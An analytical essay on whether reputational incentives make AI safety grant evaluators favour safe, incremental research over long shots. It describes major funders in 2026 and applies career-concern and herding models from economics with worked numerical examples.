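# Do reputational incentives push AI safety funders toward safe, incremental research?

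## Who decides AI safety grants, and who judges the deciders

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of building systems that follow human intent and stay under human control as they grow more capable. AI companies pay for some of this research. Nonprofits, universities and small independent groups that rely on grants do most of the rest, and a few philanthropists provide most of the grant money.

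Those philanthropists seldom pick the projects. They leave that to evaluators, meaning foundation grantmakers, panel reviewers and the outsiders whom some funds pay to recommend grants. In early 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full time, each with tens of millions of dollars a year in funding to assess, on average. Evaluators keep their budgets, jobs and influence only while donors and peers think they judge well.

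Some research will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. An evaluator who backs such research will mostly fund failures, even if every choice was right, and may come to look like a poor judge. Someone who funds projects with modest, dependable results runs much less of that risk. If evaluators respond to this difference, they will shift money toward safe research for reasons unrelated to its value. How much they respond probably depends on who can see their choices and who can punish them.

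### One grant, from donor to researcher

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, which was its largest AI safety grant at that point.

Coefficient's main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Donors have the final say. They can override a recommendation, restrict what evaluators may support, or leave a field altogether, as Good Ventures did with some of Coefficient's smaller causes in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide that draws on interviews with grantmakers, says donors have less context than an evaluator's colleagues and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient,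 so it has little reason to exaggerate friction between donors and evaluators.

Coefficient's senior staff, who sit between the donor and the evaluator, read the written case for a grant, along with the evaluator's doubts and a forecast of the odds of success, and can turn it down. In practice they often defer to the evaluator. According to Coefficient Giving's 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the evaluator who investigated it. Coefficient also gives more freedom to staff whose judgement it has come to trust, and lets experienced people approve some grants on short notice. An evaluator's discretion is the money and freedom of choice they can expect in future rounds, and it can be very large. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, told applicants in 2026 that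 a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

Grantmakers know far more about the applications they evaluate than anyone above them does. They question applicants, find people who have worked closely with them, and consult experts who can judge the output. But they can quantify little of what they learn. 80,000 Hours found that evaluators in AI safety rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. A senior colleague who took no part in those conversations will have trouble judging whether a hunch is well founded.

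The researchers know the work best, but they also have the strongest motive to overstate its merits. Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Neither condition concerns whether the research works, which makes sense because a funder can count new staff within a year but may wait many years to learn whether a theory of alignment was right. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups, so Resolution's researchers will also become evaluators.

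People outside the chain see only parts of it. Coefficient's update credits two grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, with recommending more than $70 million for the research group Redwood Research, but it credits no individual with the Resolution grant. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that people in the job get no social credit for much of the good they do. Other funders learn which organisations have support because they often share grantees. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI listed Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main backers.

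### The funders at the end of 2026

Coefficient is by far the largest of the established funders. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. (80,000 Hours puts the 2025 figure above $400 million, probably because it counts more kinds of work.) Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is the second largest. It directed about $60 million toward AI safety in 2025 and was on course for several times that in 2026.

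The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It relies on temporary recommenders rather than permanent grantmakers, and they study applicants for a month or two before returning to their usual work. The Long-Term Future Fund is smaller, at roughly $3 million a year. It takes donations from the public and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many to individuals and new projects that larger funders would mostly overlook.

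The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, has far more money than any of these and a much shorter record. Its tax filing valued the stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its grants that year came to only about $41 million, nearly all of it for community organisations. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million of it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing. In *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the foundation promises at least $1 billion over the following year, spread over disease research, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. AI model safety is part of the resilience programme, which Zaremba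 introduced in *Resilience in the age of AI*. A rough guess for that programme's 2026 spending is $250 million.

Governments also fund alignment research, on a smaller scale. Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced the first 60 awards from it. OpenAI committed $7.5 million of that in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Several of Resolution's founders came from the team that ran the programme, so they have been on both sides of grantmaking within about a year.

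The largest sums have yet to arrive. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the stock market in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company had put shares worth about $74 billion into a public benefit fund, with no announced timetable for spending them. Employees have pledged perhaps $23 billion more, which the company will match, but most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their stakes, though the company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. Tuna and Moskovitz, who were also early investors, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving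 for all causes, a projection that *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties to the listings of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody knows what fraction will go to safety, but donors new to the field will have to decide which evaluators to trust, with little evidence beyond visible results and word of mouth.

### Incremental work and long shots

Incremental research extends known methods and is likely to give a visible result within a year or two. Coefficient's three-year, $68 million grant renewal for Epoch AI is a good example. Epoch measures progress in AI by running benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do, and by collecting data on the computing power and money behind the models. The grant will let Epoch roughly triple its capacity and add work on the economics of AI. Some of the new benchmarks may turn out badly, but Epoch will still produce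 benchmarks that anyone can look at. The work is still important, because a government that wants to regulate AI needs to know how fast it is advancing.

Resolution pursues long-shot agendas, which will probably fail but have a high expected value because success would matter so much. Its founders want principled reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in training will keep doing so in situations nobody can control. One route is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simple learning algorithms but none for neural networks, which modern AI runs on. Resolution does not expect to close that gap, but hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training practice as close to those assumptions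 as it can. It describes its programme as a set of bets "all of which could fail", and its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

Several research projects that are each likely to fail can together have a fairly good chance of producing at least one success. Suppose Resolution ran eight lines of research, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence probably makes the estimate too high, since one mistaken assumption about neural networks could make several lines fail at once. Still, an evaluator's record looks very different depending on whether observers score the grant as one project or as eight.

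### Expected value and hits-based giving

The expected value of a grant is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Open Philanthropy illustrated this in 2016 with two hypothetical $1 million grants. The safe grant is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The risky one has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, a funder who cares only about expected value is indifferent between them.

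From this Open Philanthropy drew a policy it called hits-based giving, which accepts many failed grants because a few great successes will probably account for most of the good. It was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail. Its main evidence was historical, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's private funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill. But these cases were chosen because they worked. Open Philanthropy conceded that survivorship bias might play some part, and nobody has a full count of the gambles that failed.

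In the 2016 statement, Open Philanthropy's leadership also acknowledged that it feared staff would think ahead to a grant's public write-up and avoid anything too hard to justify there. It therefore had other employees write the public version after the decision.

Coefficient Giving's current policy, set out in *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the two imaginary grants and the historical cases but is more guarded. It no longer includes the sentence about work more than 90% likely to fail. Coefficient now expects many grants to do about as well as predicted, some to have no effect, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It declines projects if it cannot say what success would look like. It also accepts that uncertainty can be a practical reason to prefer the lower-risk option, because failed bets have real downsides and its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

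That last point has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a typical grant is worth 2 units of good per dollar, and an evaluator estimates two unusual proposals at 10 units each. One estimate rests on solid data, so the evaluator gives it a weight of 80%, for an adjusted value of 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4. The other is mostly guesswork and gets a weight of 20%, which gives 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6. The speculative proposal scores much lower even though both had the same initial estimate and the calculation doesn't take anyone's reputation into account.

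### The reputation-neutral benchmark

To call a set of grants too cautious, one needs something to compare it with. The natural comparison is with the grants that an evaluator with the same information and the same budget would choose if only expected value mattered. This is the reputation-neutral benchmark. In symbols, the evaluator picks the set of grants $G$ that maximises

$$\sum_{g \in G} E[V_g \mid I] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g \in G} c_g \le B,$$

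where $V_g$ is the good that grant $g$ does, $c_g$ is its cost, $I$ is what the evaluator knew at the time and $B$ is the budget. Reputational bias is the part of the gap between the actual grants and this set that comes from the evaluator's concern for how the choices will look.

The formula excludes hindsight because $I$ covers only what is known by the day of the decision. It counts the harm a failed project does in the world, such as when poor research discredits a promising approach, but not the effect of the failure on the evaluator's standing. That effect is excluded even when the evaluator's motives are unselfish. For example, a grantmaker may pass over an excellent long shot for fear that a failure would cost the team next year's budget, and with it many other good grants. That may be wise given how donors behave, but it is still a departure from the benchmark caused by reputation.

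The benchmark is easy to define but very hard to observe, because an outsider sees the same decision whether the evaluator feared failure or honestly thought the safe grant was better. An evaluator might turn down a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths in favour of a grant certain to prevent 450. On those figures, the choice prevents 50 fewer deaths in expectation, and fear of failure could explain it. But if the evaluator honestly put the chance of success at 8%, the long shot would prevent only 400 deaths in expectation, and the safe grant was the correct choice.

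Success rates are no more informative. If a fund made ten grants, each with the same 10% chance of success as the risky one above, all ten would fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), however good the fund's judgement. A fund whose grants nearly always succeed might be timid, or it might have found excellent safe projects.

Funders may also have cautious portfolios for reasons unrelated to reputation. Good long shots may be scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find so few that were both excellent and ready to fund. He also blamed a shortage of grantmakers. Staff time limits grantmaking as money does, and renewing a grant to a familiar group takes much less of it than working out a new research programme and finding someone to lead it. Coefficient Giving's Muehlhauser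 gives similar reasons why even groups that perform well can stay short of money. Some are waiting for review, and others could use more money productively, but not productively enough to beat the alternatives.

Concern for reputation can also push evaluators toward risky research. Coefficient tells its staff and the public that it values unconventional bets, so an evaluator who wants to look bold to their employer might back long shots that fall below the benchmark.

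## How observers infer judgement from results, and when that discourages long shots

Reputation can push evaluators toward safe or risky grants, depending on what other people conclude when a grant succeeds or fails. Donors and senior colleagues can't observe an evaluator's judgement directly, so they infer it from results, which also depend on luck. Evaluators who foresee this have a reason to pick grants partly to protect or improve their reputations. Economists call such incentives career concerns.

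The standard model comes from *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which the economist Holmstrom first wrote in 1982. It describes company managers but fits evaluators with little change. Nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is, and everyone starts from the same rough estimate. The manager then produces a result that depends on ability, effort and luck, and employers use it to improve their estimate. Because employers compete for talent, the manager's next wage follows the new estimate.

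An evaluator's main reward is discretion rather than pay. In *Managerial Reputation, Risk-Taking, and Imperfect Capital Markets*, Asano models a similar situation, in which investment managers choose how risky a project to back knowing that their reputation affects how much money they can raise in future.

### How opinions change

Suppose people's estimate of a manager's ability before period $t$ is $m_t$, and they hold it with precision $h_t$. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high number means that people feel sure. They then see a result $z_t$, from which they have subtracted the effort they expected. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, and luck has precision $h_\varepsilon$, the new estimate and its precision are

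$$m_{t+1} = \frac{h_t m_t + h_\varepsilon z_t}{h_t + h_\varepsilon}, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + h_\varepsilon.$$

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest result. Each result counts for less when luck plays a larger role, and also as the record grows. If people's initial estimate of a manager counts as much as one result, the first result gets half the weight, the second a third and the tenth an eleventh. A single failure can therefore do very little damage to someone with a long record but serious damage to a newcomer, and almost every evaluator will be a newcomer to donors with recent AI wealth.

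Career concerns are often useful. Another economist, Fama, had argued in 1980 that managers would behave well simply to protect their standing in the job market. Holmstrom found that this holds only under narrow assumptions, but people with unproven ability do work hard in his model. Employers aren't fooled, since they expect the extra effort, yet anyone who holds back looks less able than they are. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the paper, which left the results qualitatively the same.)

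*The Theory of the Firm* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1987) describes Wolfson's 1985 study of American oil-drilling partnerships. Outside investors bore most of the cost of exploration, and the general partner bore most of the cost of completing a well. The general partner therefore had a motive to abandon wells that the investors would have wanted finished. But general partners also needed investors for their next venture, and Wolfson found that they completed more wells than short-sighted self-interest would have justified. Some of the problem remained, and share prices reflected it.

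Holmstrom argued that much of a manager's talent lies in picking good prospects, so every investment is also a test of the person who picked it. The firm cares about how much money the project makes, while the manager cares about what the result will lead people to believe about that talent, and a project can be excellent for one and terrible for the other.

### A safe grant and a long shot

Suppose observers think an evaluator is equally likely to be good or poor. The evaluator can recommend one of two grants that cost the same. The safe grant succeeds with probability 0.9 if a good evaluator chose it and 0.7 if a poor one did, and success is worth 1 unit of value. The long shot succeeds with probability 0.08 or 0.02 respectively, and success is worth 40 units. These numbers are invented, but the structure matches Holmstrom's example of talented and untalented managers.

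Let $\mu$ be the current belief that the evaluator is good, $a$ the chance of success with a good evaluator and $b$ the chance with a poor one. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\mu a}{\mu a + (1-\mu) b}, \qquad \Pr(\text{good} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\mu (1-a)}{\mu (1-a) + (1-\mu)(1-b)}.$$

If the safe grant succeeds, for example, the belief rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 0.56.

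| | Chance of success | Expected value | Belief after success | Belief after failure | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe grant | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Long shot | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The long shot does two and a half times as much good in expectation, so a funder who ignored reputation would choose it. Even a poor evaluator would do slightly more good with it (0.02 × 40 = 0.8, compared with 0.7).

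A failed long shot barely hurts the evaluator's reputation, because nearly all long shots fail no matter who chooses them. The rare success improves it a lot. With the safe grant, success helps slightly and the rare failure does serious damage. The effects cancel exactly for each grant, so the average belief about the evaluator is 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the safe grant and 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.484 = 0.5 for the long shot.

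Holmstrom showed that this is true in general. If observers understand the odds, their current belief about an evaluator equals the average of what they might believe after seeing the result, so no choice of project can raise or lower the evaluator's reputation on average. An evaluator whose rewards rise in proportion to reputation therefore has no reason to avoid long shots, and the slightest concern for doing good would be enough to favour them. The argument that long shots usually fail, and that failure makes people look bad, is incomplete.

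A common complaint is that evaluators get blamed for failures but get no credit for successes. Even then, the safe grant in the example would be worse for the evaluator's reputation than the long shot. If successes left observers' belief at 0.5 and failures lowered it as before, the average would be 0.45 with the safe grant and about 0.485 with the long shot. The safe grant fails less often, but each failure lowers belief so much more that the average drop is larger.

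Dislike of risk doesn't explain the bias either. Suppose an evaluator's satisfaction is the square root of their reputation, so that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Their average satisfaction is 0.700 with the safe grant, 0.706 with the long shot and 0.707 with no grant. This evaluator would prefer to make no grant, but would choose the long shot over the safe grant because its result reveals less about their judgement.

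That preference for doing nothing is a more serious problem. Holmstrom's risk-averse manager would claim that no worthwhile project was available, and nobody could disprove it. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017) reach the same result with a related model in their survey of this research, *Assessing Managerial Ability*. If the claim is plausible, the manager never undertakes anything. AI safety evaluators usually have to spend their budgets eventually, but they can still decline any particular long shot or report that few good ones exist.

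Observers also rarely learn what would have happened to a rejected proposal. In *Managerial career concerns and investments in information*, Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor find that when people see results only for accepted projects, managers put too much effort into checking projects before accepting them. Managers in that model still choose the right projects, but in grantmaking the extra checking uses up scarce staff time, especially for long shots.

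### When an evaluator needs to stay above a threshold

Reputation sometimes affects discretion through a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a donor renews a budget or an employer keeps an evaluator. Hermalin and Weisbach describe a simple version in which a board sees one signal of a chief executive's ability, updates its estimate, and decides whether to replace the executive.

Suppose a donor continues to trust the evaluator only if belief in the evaluator's judgement stays at 0.5 or above. The safe grant keeps that trust 80% of the time, and the long shot keeps it 5% of the time. A failed long shot lowers belief by less than two percentage points, but that is enough to lose the donor's trust when the threshold is exactly 0.5. The evaluator therefore has a strong reason to choose the safe grant, even though the donor understands the odds and interprets the result correctly.

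Lowering the bar to 0.4 reverses this. A funder who backs the long shot now always keeps the donor's trust, since the donor's belief is still 0.48 even after a failure. Backing the safe grant still loses that trust 20% of the time, because failure lowers the belief to 0.25.

A bar at exactly 0.5 is hard to justify if the replacement would be equally unproven. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the new chief executive comes from the same pool as the old one and the board loses something by switching, so it tolerates a current executive whose estimated ability is somewhat below average. In the example, a switching loss equivalent to two percentage points of belief would be enough to protect the evaluator after one failed long shot. Good AI safety grantmakers are scarce and take time to replace, so a large foundation's staff probably have at least that much protection. A temporary recommender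 probably has less, because a fund can invite someone else next time.

The protection also weakens with repeated failures. Seven failed long shots in a row would lower observers' belief that an evaluator is good from 0.5 to 0.39, even though a good evaluator has a 56% chance of starting with seven failures.

How much this matters depends on how the evaluator weighs doing good now against keeping discretion. With the bar at 0.5, the long shot does 1.2 more units of good on average but lowers the chance of keeping discretion by 75 percentage points. An evaluator who cares about both will choose the safe grant if discretion is worth more than 1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6 units, which is what two safe grants achieve on average. Someone who expects to make dozens more grants could easily value it that highly, even for unselfish reasons. But an unselfish evaluator should count only how much more good their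 future grants would do than a replacement's, which may be small.

Thresholds can also encourage gambling. Suppose belief has fallen to 0.4 and the donor will require 0.5 at the next review. A successful safe grant would raise belief only to 0.46, while a successful long shot would raise it to 0.73. The evaluator can therefore meet the threshold only by funding a long shot that succeeds, which happens about 4% of the time. Almost any long shot would do, including one that is a poor use of money.

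### When observers misjudge the odds

Now suppose the observers mistake the long shot for a safe grant. If it fails, they conclude that the evaluator couldn't manage something that works 80% of the time, and their belief falls to 0.25, instead of the 0.48 it would fall to if they knew the grant was a long shot. If it succeeds, they treat the success as routine and raise their belief only to 0.56. The evaluator's average reputation is now about 0.27 after a long shot, compared with 0.5 after a safe grant. This biases the evaluator toward safe grants even without a threshold or a dislike of risk.

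Holmstrom showed that evaluators can become too cautious if they can't prove the odds of a particular project, even if observers learn that some grants are long shots and so aren't wrong on average. In his example, a project either gains 1 or loses 1. An untalented manager succeeds half the time. A talented manager succeeds with probability $s$, which only the manager sees and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The firm wants the manager to invest whenever $s$ is above 0.5.

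Suppose the firm expects the manager to do that. The projects that go ahead will then have an $s$ between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, and the firm will judge every result against that average. A manager whose project has an $s$ of 0.6 would lose reputation on average by going ahead, because the project, though worthwhile, is weaker than the firm assumes. The manager therefore invests only if $s$ is at least 0.75. Once the firm realises this, it assumes an average of 0.875, which becomes the manager's new minimum. The minimum keeps rising in this way until nobody invests.

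A total collapse requires two extreme assumptions from Holmstrom's model, that the manager doesn't care whether the project makes money and that turning it down doesn't affect their reputation. Evaluators who care about the research would still fund some long shots. But the mechanism fits grants whose odds are hard to document. An evaluator may find a long shot that is well worth funding at a 5% chance of success, but have to answer to donors who assume that a competent person would have insisted on 15%.

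Evidence about a project's odds should therefore reduce the reputational risk of backing a long shot. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, finds that when managers don't know their own ability and can prove how good a project is, they do so and make the best choice. Coefficient's written forecasts provide part of that proof by recording that the evaluator thought failure was likely, but a colleague still has to decide whether a 5% chance of success was a reasonable estimate or an excuse.

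Psychology makes the problem worse in some ways, but not all. Hermalin and Weisbach review evidence that people put too much weight on new information and too little on base rates. In one example, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 1%. People often say that someone who tests positive has a more than 90% chance of having the disease, when the true chance is below 1%.

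However, overreaction alone does little harm to long shots. An observer who counted every result twice would lower their belief to 0.47 after a failed long shot and to 0.10 after a failed safe grant. The tendency to blame people for what their circumstances caused is more relevant. Someone who sees a failed grant and forgets how hard the problem was is in effect mistaking a long shot for a safe grant.

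Timing also matters. Hermalin and Weisbach present a version of a 1989 model by Stein in which an executive can make this year's results look better by reducing the firm's long-term value. Investors expect this and discount the results accordingly. The executive does it anyway, because results without the expected boost would suggest low ability. Hermalin and Weisbach also cite a 2005 survey in which most executives were willing to sacrifice long-term value to meet short-term earnings targets. Something similar could happen to an evaluator whose budget is reviewed each year. If donors have come to expect papers and benchmarks by each review, an evaluator who funds ten-year projects will have less to show than donors expect from a capable evaluator.

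### Why reputation sometimes produces too much risk

Several models from the same line of research predict the opposite bias. In Hermalin's 1993 variation on Holmstrom's model, as summarised by Hermalin and Weisbach, observers know how risky each project is. A risk-averse manager then prefers the riskiest project, whatever its expected return. Observers give little weight to a very noisy result, so the manager's reputation changes little.

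For example, suppose ability has a variance of 1 and the manager can choose a quieter project, in which luck has a variance of 1, or a noisier one, in which luck has a variance of 4. If observers can see the choice, they give the quieter project's result a weight of one half, and the manager's future reputation has a variance of 0.5. They give the noisier project's result a weight of one fifth, and the variance of reputation falls to 0.2. If observers can't see the choice and assume the project is the quieter one, they give either result a weight of one half, so the noisier project produces a variance of 1.25. A manager who dislikes risk will therefore choose the noisier project when observers can see the choice and the quieter one when they can't.

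Citci and Inci (2016) apply similar reasoning to dismissal. In their model, a chief executive loses her job if the firm finds she is below average, so she takes excessive risks to make poor results hard to interpret. The evaluator in the example has the same motive when the bar is 0.4, because only the safe grant can then expose the evaluator as a poor judge.

Excessive investment can also result from the way firms protect their managers. *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (Holmstrom and Ricart i Costa, 1986) shows that the best contract works like a financial option on the manager's reputation. Pay rises after good news, because otherwise a rival would hire the manager away, but it doesn't fall after bad news, because the firm insures the manager against that risk. The manager gains from success and loses nothing from failure, so the manager wants to invest too much, and the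 firm responds by rationing capital.

But this doesn't necessarily help long shots. If an evaluator's position could improve from its level at a belief of 0.5 but never worsen, the safe grant would bring an average gain in reputation of 0.05 and the long shot only 0.015. The evaluator would be too eager to recommend either grant, and would prefer the safe one because it offers a better chance of some improvement. The evaluator would prefer the long shot only if the rewards were concentrated at very high levels of reputation, such as a promotion that required a belief of at least 0.7.

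Evaluators may also know their own ability better than others do. Holmstrom suggested that an undervalued manager would then take risks to prove their worth, which would make risk-taking itself a sign of talent. Less able managers would have a reason to take the same risks. Chen finds that managers who privately know their ability always invest too much in risky projects, even if they can prove how good a project is. In that model, the safe option is an established market with a known return, which reveals nothing about the manager's talent, while success in the new market depends partly on that talent.

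Renewing a grant to a well-known organisation resembles Chen's safe option, because it would probably go well whoever recommended it. A talented evaluator who wants recognition may find renewals frustrating and look for a bolder grant. The safe grant in the worked example is different, because observers can learn a lot from its result about who chose it. If they draw no conclusions from the choice itself, an evaluator who knows they are good can expect an average reputation of 0.53 from the safe grant and 0.51 from the long shot. For a poor evaluator the figures are 0.47 and 0.49. The good evaluator therefore prefers the safe grant, while the poor one prefers the long shot, where failure is easy to excuse. Observers who worked this out would begin to treat choosing a long shot as a sign of poor judgement, which would discourage good evaluators from doing it.

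Caruana and Celentani (2002) find in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation* that the direction of the bias can depend on a manager's existing reputation. In their model, only good managers can foresee whether a project will succeed, and managers learn on the job whether they are good. Managers with a low reputation invest too much, those with an intermediate reputation invest too little, and those with a high reputation invest efficiently. These distortions persist even when firms can tie pay to results. The firm sometimes has to pay generously after a poor outcome, because the right decision may damage the manager's career.

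Declining to invest can also make a manager look bad. In another of Hermalin and Weisbach's examples, able managers receive useful information about which projects are good, and the others receive none. If observers expect every able manager to invest, anyone who declines reveals that they have no information. Uninformed managers therefore pick a project at random, even though they lose money on average, because a lucky guess might make them look able. But if observers expect able managers to decline, and regard anyone who invests as incompetent, nobody invests. Both patterns are self-sustaining, so two funders with equally talented staff could end up with opposite habits.

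Hermalin and Weisbach show that a contract can solve this by rewarding success and penalizing failure, so that only managers with real information go ahead. This is a problem for hits-based giving, because a funder that removes every penalty for failed grants will make it easier for evaluators to recommend good long shots, but also easier for those with no particular insight to recommend bad ones.

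### Where long shots are most likely to lose out

The models' conclusions differ largely because of their assumptions about what observers know and what the evaluator stands to lose. They most clearly predict underfunding when observers can't distinguish a sensible long shot from an ordinary project that went wrong. Even when observers can tell the two apart, long shots are still at a disadvantage if the evaluator's reputation is barely high enough to keep their discretion and a replacement would be easy to find. Either problem is worse if nobody notices the long shots that an evaluator turns down. The bias against long shots weakens, or reverses, if observers know the odds and tolerate a small loss of confidence in the evaluator, if the evaluator needs a spectacular success to restore their reputation, or if colleagues regard caution as a sign of having no ideas.

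In AI safety, these conditions vary along the chain from donor to evaluator. Coefficient's senior staff have seen the odds in advance and know that a failed alignment agenda may have been a good bet, so an evaluator who answers only to them should have relatively little to fear. A wealthy donor who is new to the field may never have seen the original forecast, may not know what share of alignment research normally fails, and can easily move their money to another adviser. The models therefore predict more caution among evaluators who depend on such donors than among those who answer to experienced colleagues, even if both groups are equally able and review the same proposals. Evaluators who can't explain the odds to a donor may still point out that other respected funders made the same choice.

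## Why funders may copy one another

Pointing to other funders' choices protects an evaluator only if donors take agreement as a sign of good judgement. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may ignore their own information and copy another manager's investment because disagreement would look like poor judgement. Economists call this reputational herding.

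### Two evaluators and one proposal

Suppose Ann and Ben work for different funders and receive the same proposal. Ann decides first, and Ben sees her decision but not her reasons. Each is either good or bad at judging proposals, and nobody knows which, including Ann and Ben.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, as described in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), each evaluator investigates a proposal and gets a signal, which is a good or bad impression of it. Able evaluators all get the same signal because they respond to the same evidence. A poor evaluator's signal is pure noise, so it matches others' signals only by chance. Good signals are equally common among able and poor evaluators, so Ben can't learn anything about his ability from his signal.

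Say each evaluator is able with probability 0.5, and a poor one's signal is a coin flip. Ann and Ben are both able with probability 0.25, and then their signals always match. Otherwise they match half the time. The overall chance of a match is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. If both follow their signals, observers will conclude that

$$\Pr(\text{Ben able} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.5}{0.625} = 0.60, \qquad \Pr(\text{Ben able} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.5}{0.375} \approx 0.33.$$

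The same figures apply to Ann. Observers can draw these conclusions on the day of the decision, before anyone knows whether the research will work. That matters a lot for long-shot agendas, whose results take years to arrive and reveal little about the evaluator when they do. In the earlier example, a failed long shot lowered observers' belief in the evaluator only from 0.50 to 0.48, while disagreeing with one respected colleague lowers it to 0.33 immediately.

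Results still count for something. Suppose able evaluators' shared signal is right 80% of the time, and half of all proposals are good. Once everyone knows whether the proposal was good, belief in Ben's ability will be:

| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agreed with Ann | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Ben disagreed with Ann | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Observers blame an evaluator less for being wrong if the other evaluator is wrong too. They know that able people sometimes make the same mistake, so a joint error could mean that Ann and Ben are both able and were unlucky. An evaluator who is wrong alone doesn't have that excuse. Ben even gets less credit for being right alone than for being right when Ann is right too.

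Now suppose Ann recommends the grant and Ben's signal is bad. The two signals cancel out, so Ben thinks the proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. If he follows his own signal, his expected reputation is 0.33. If he copies Ann and observers believe he is reporting his own signal, it is about 0.56, so he copies her. Observers who understand this will learn nothing from his agreement, and his reputation will stay at 0.5. Ben still has no reason to disagree, because doing so would reveal that his signal differed from Ann's.

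Ann is happy for Ben to copy her, since she is unsure of her own ability and his agreement protects her reputation too. Any later evaluators also copy her, so ten funders can support or reject a proposal based on one person's signal.

The model assumes that people eventually learn whether a project was good even if nobody invested in it, which is usually not true of grantmaking. If Ann funds the proposal and Ben declines, her grant will produce the result that might embarrass him. If both decline, nobody will find out whether they were wrong. Funders can therefore stay wrong about a long shot for much longer if they all reject it than if they all fund it.

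### Copying without shared errors

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, proved that Scharfstein and Stein's result doesn't depend on able evaluators making the same mistakes, except in a special case. Scharfstein and Stein had believed that it did.

Suppose able evaluators are still right 80% of the time but now make their mistakes independently. Observers then judge Ben only on whether he was right, and their belief that he is able rises to 0.62 if he was and falls to 0.29 if he wasn't. If proposals are equally likely to be good or bad, Ben gains nothing by copying Ann when their signals conflict. This holds only when the odds are even. Suppose instead that 60% of proposals like this one are good. Ann's good signal and Ben's bad one cancel out, so Ben thinks the proposal has a 60% chance of being good, and siding with Ann gives him the better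 chance of looking right. His expected reputation is 0.48 if he agrees with her and 0.42 if he doesn't.

Copying can be wasteful here. Suppose a good project does 1 unit more good than the next best use of the money, and a bad one does 2 units less. With a 60% chance that the project is good, Ben's grant has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. A donor who knew both signals would want Ben to decline, but he recommends the grant anyway.

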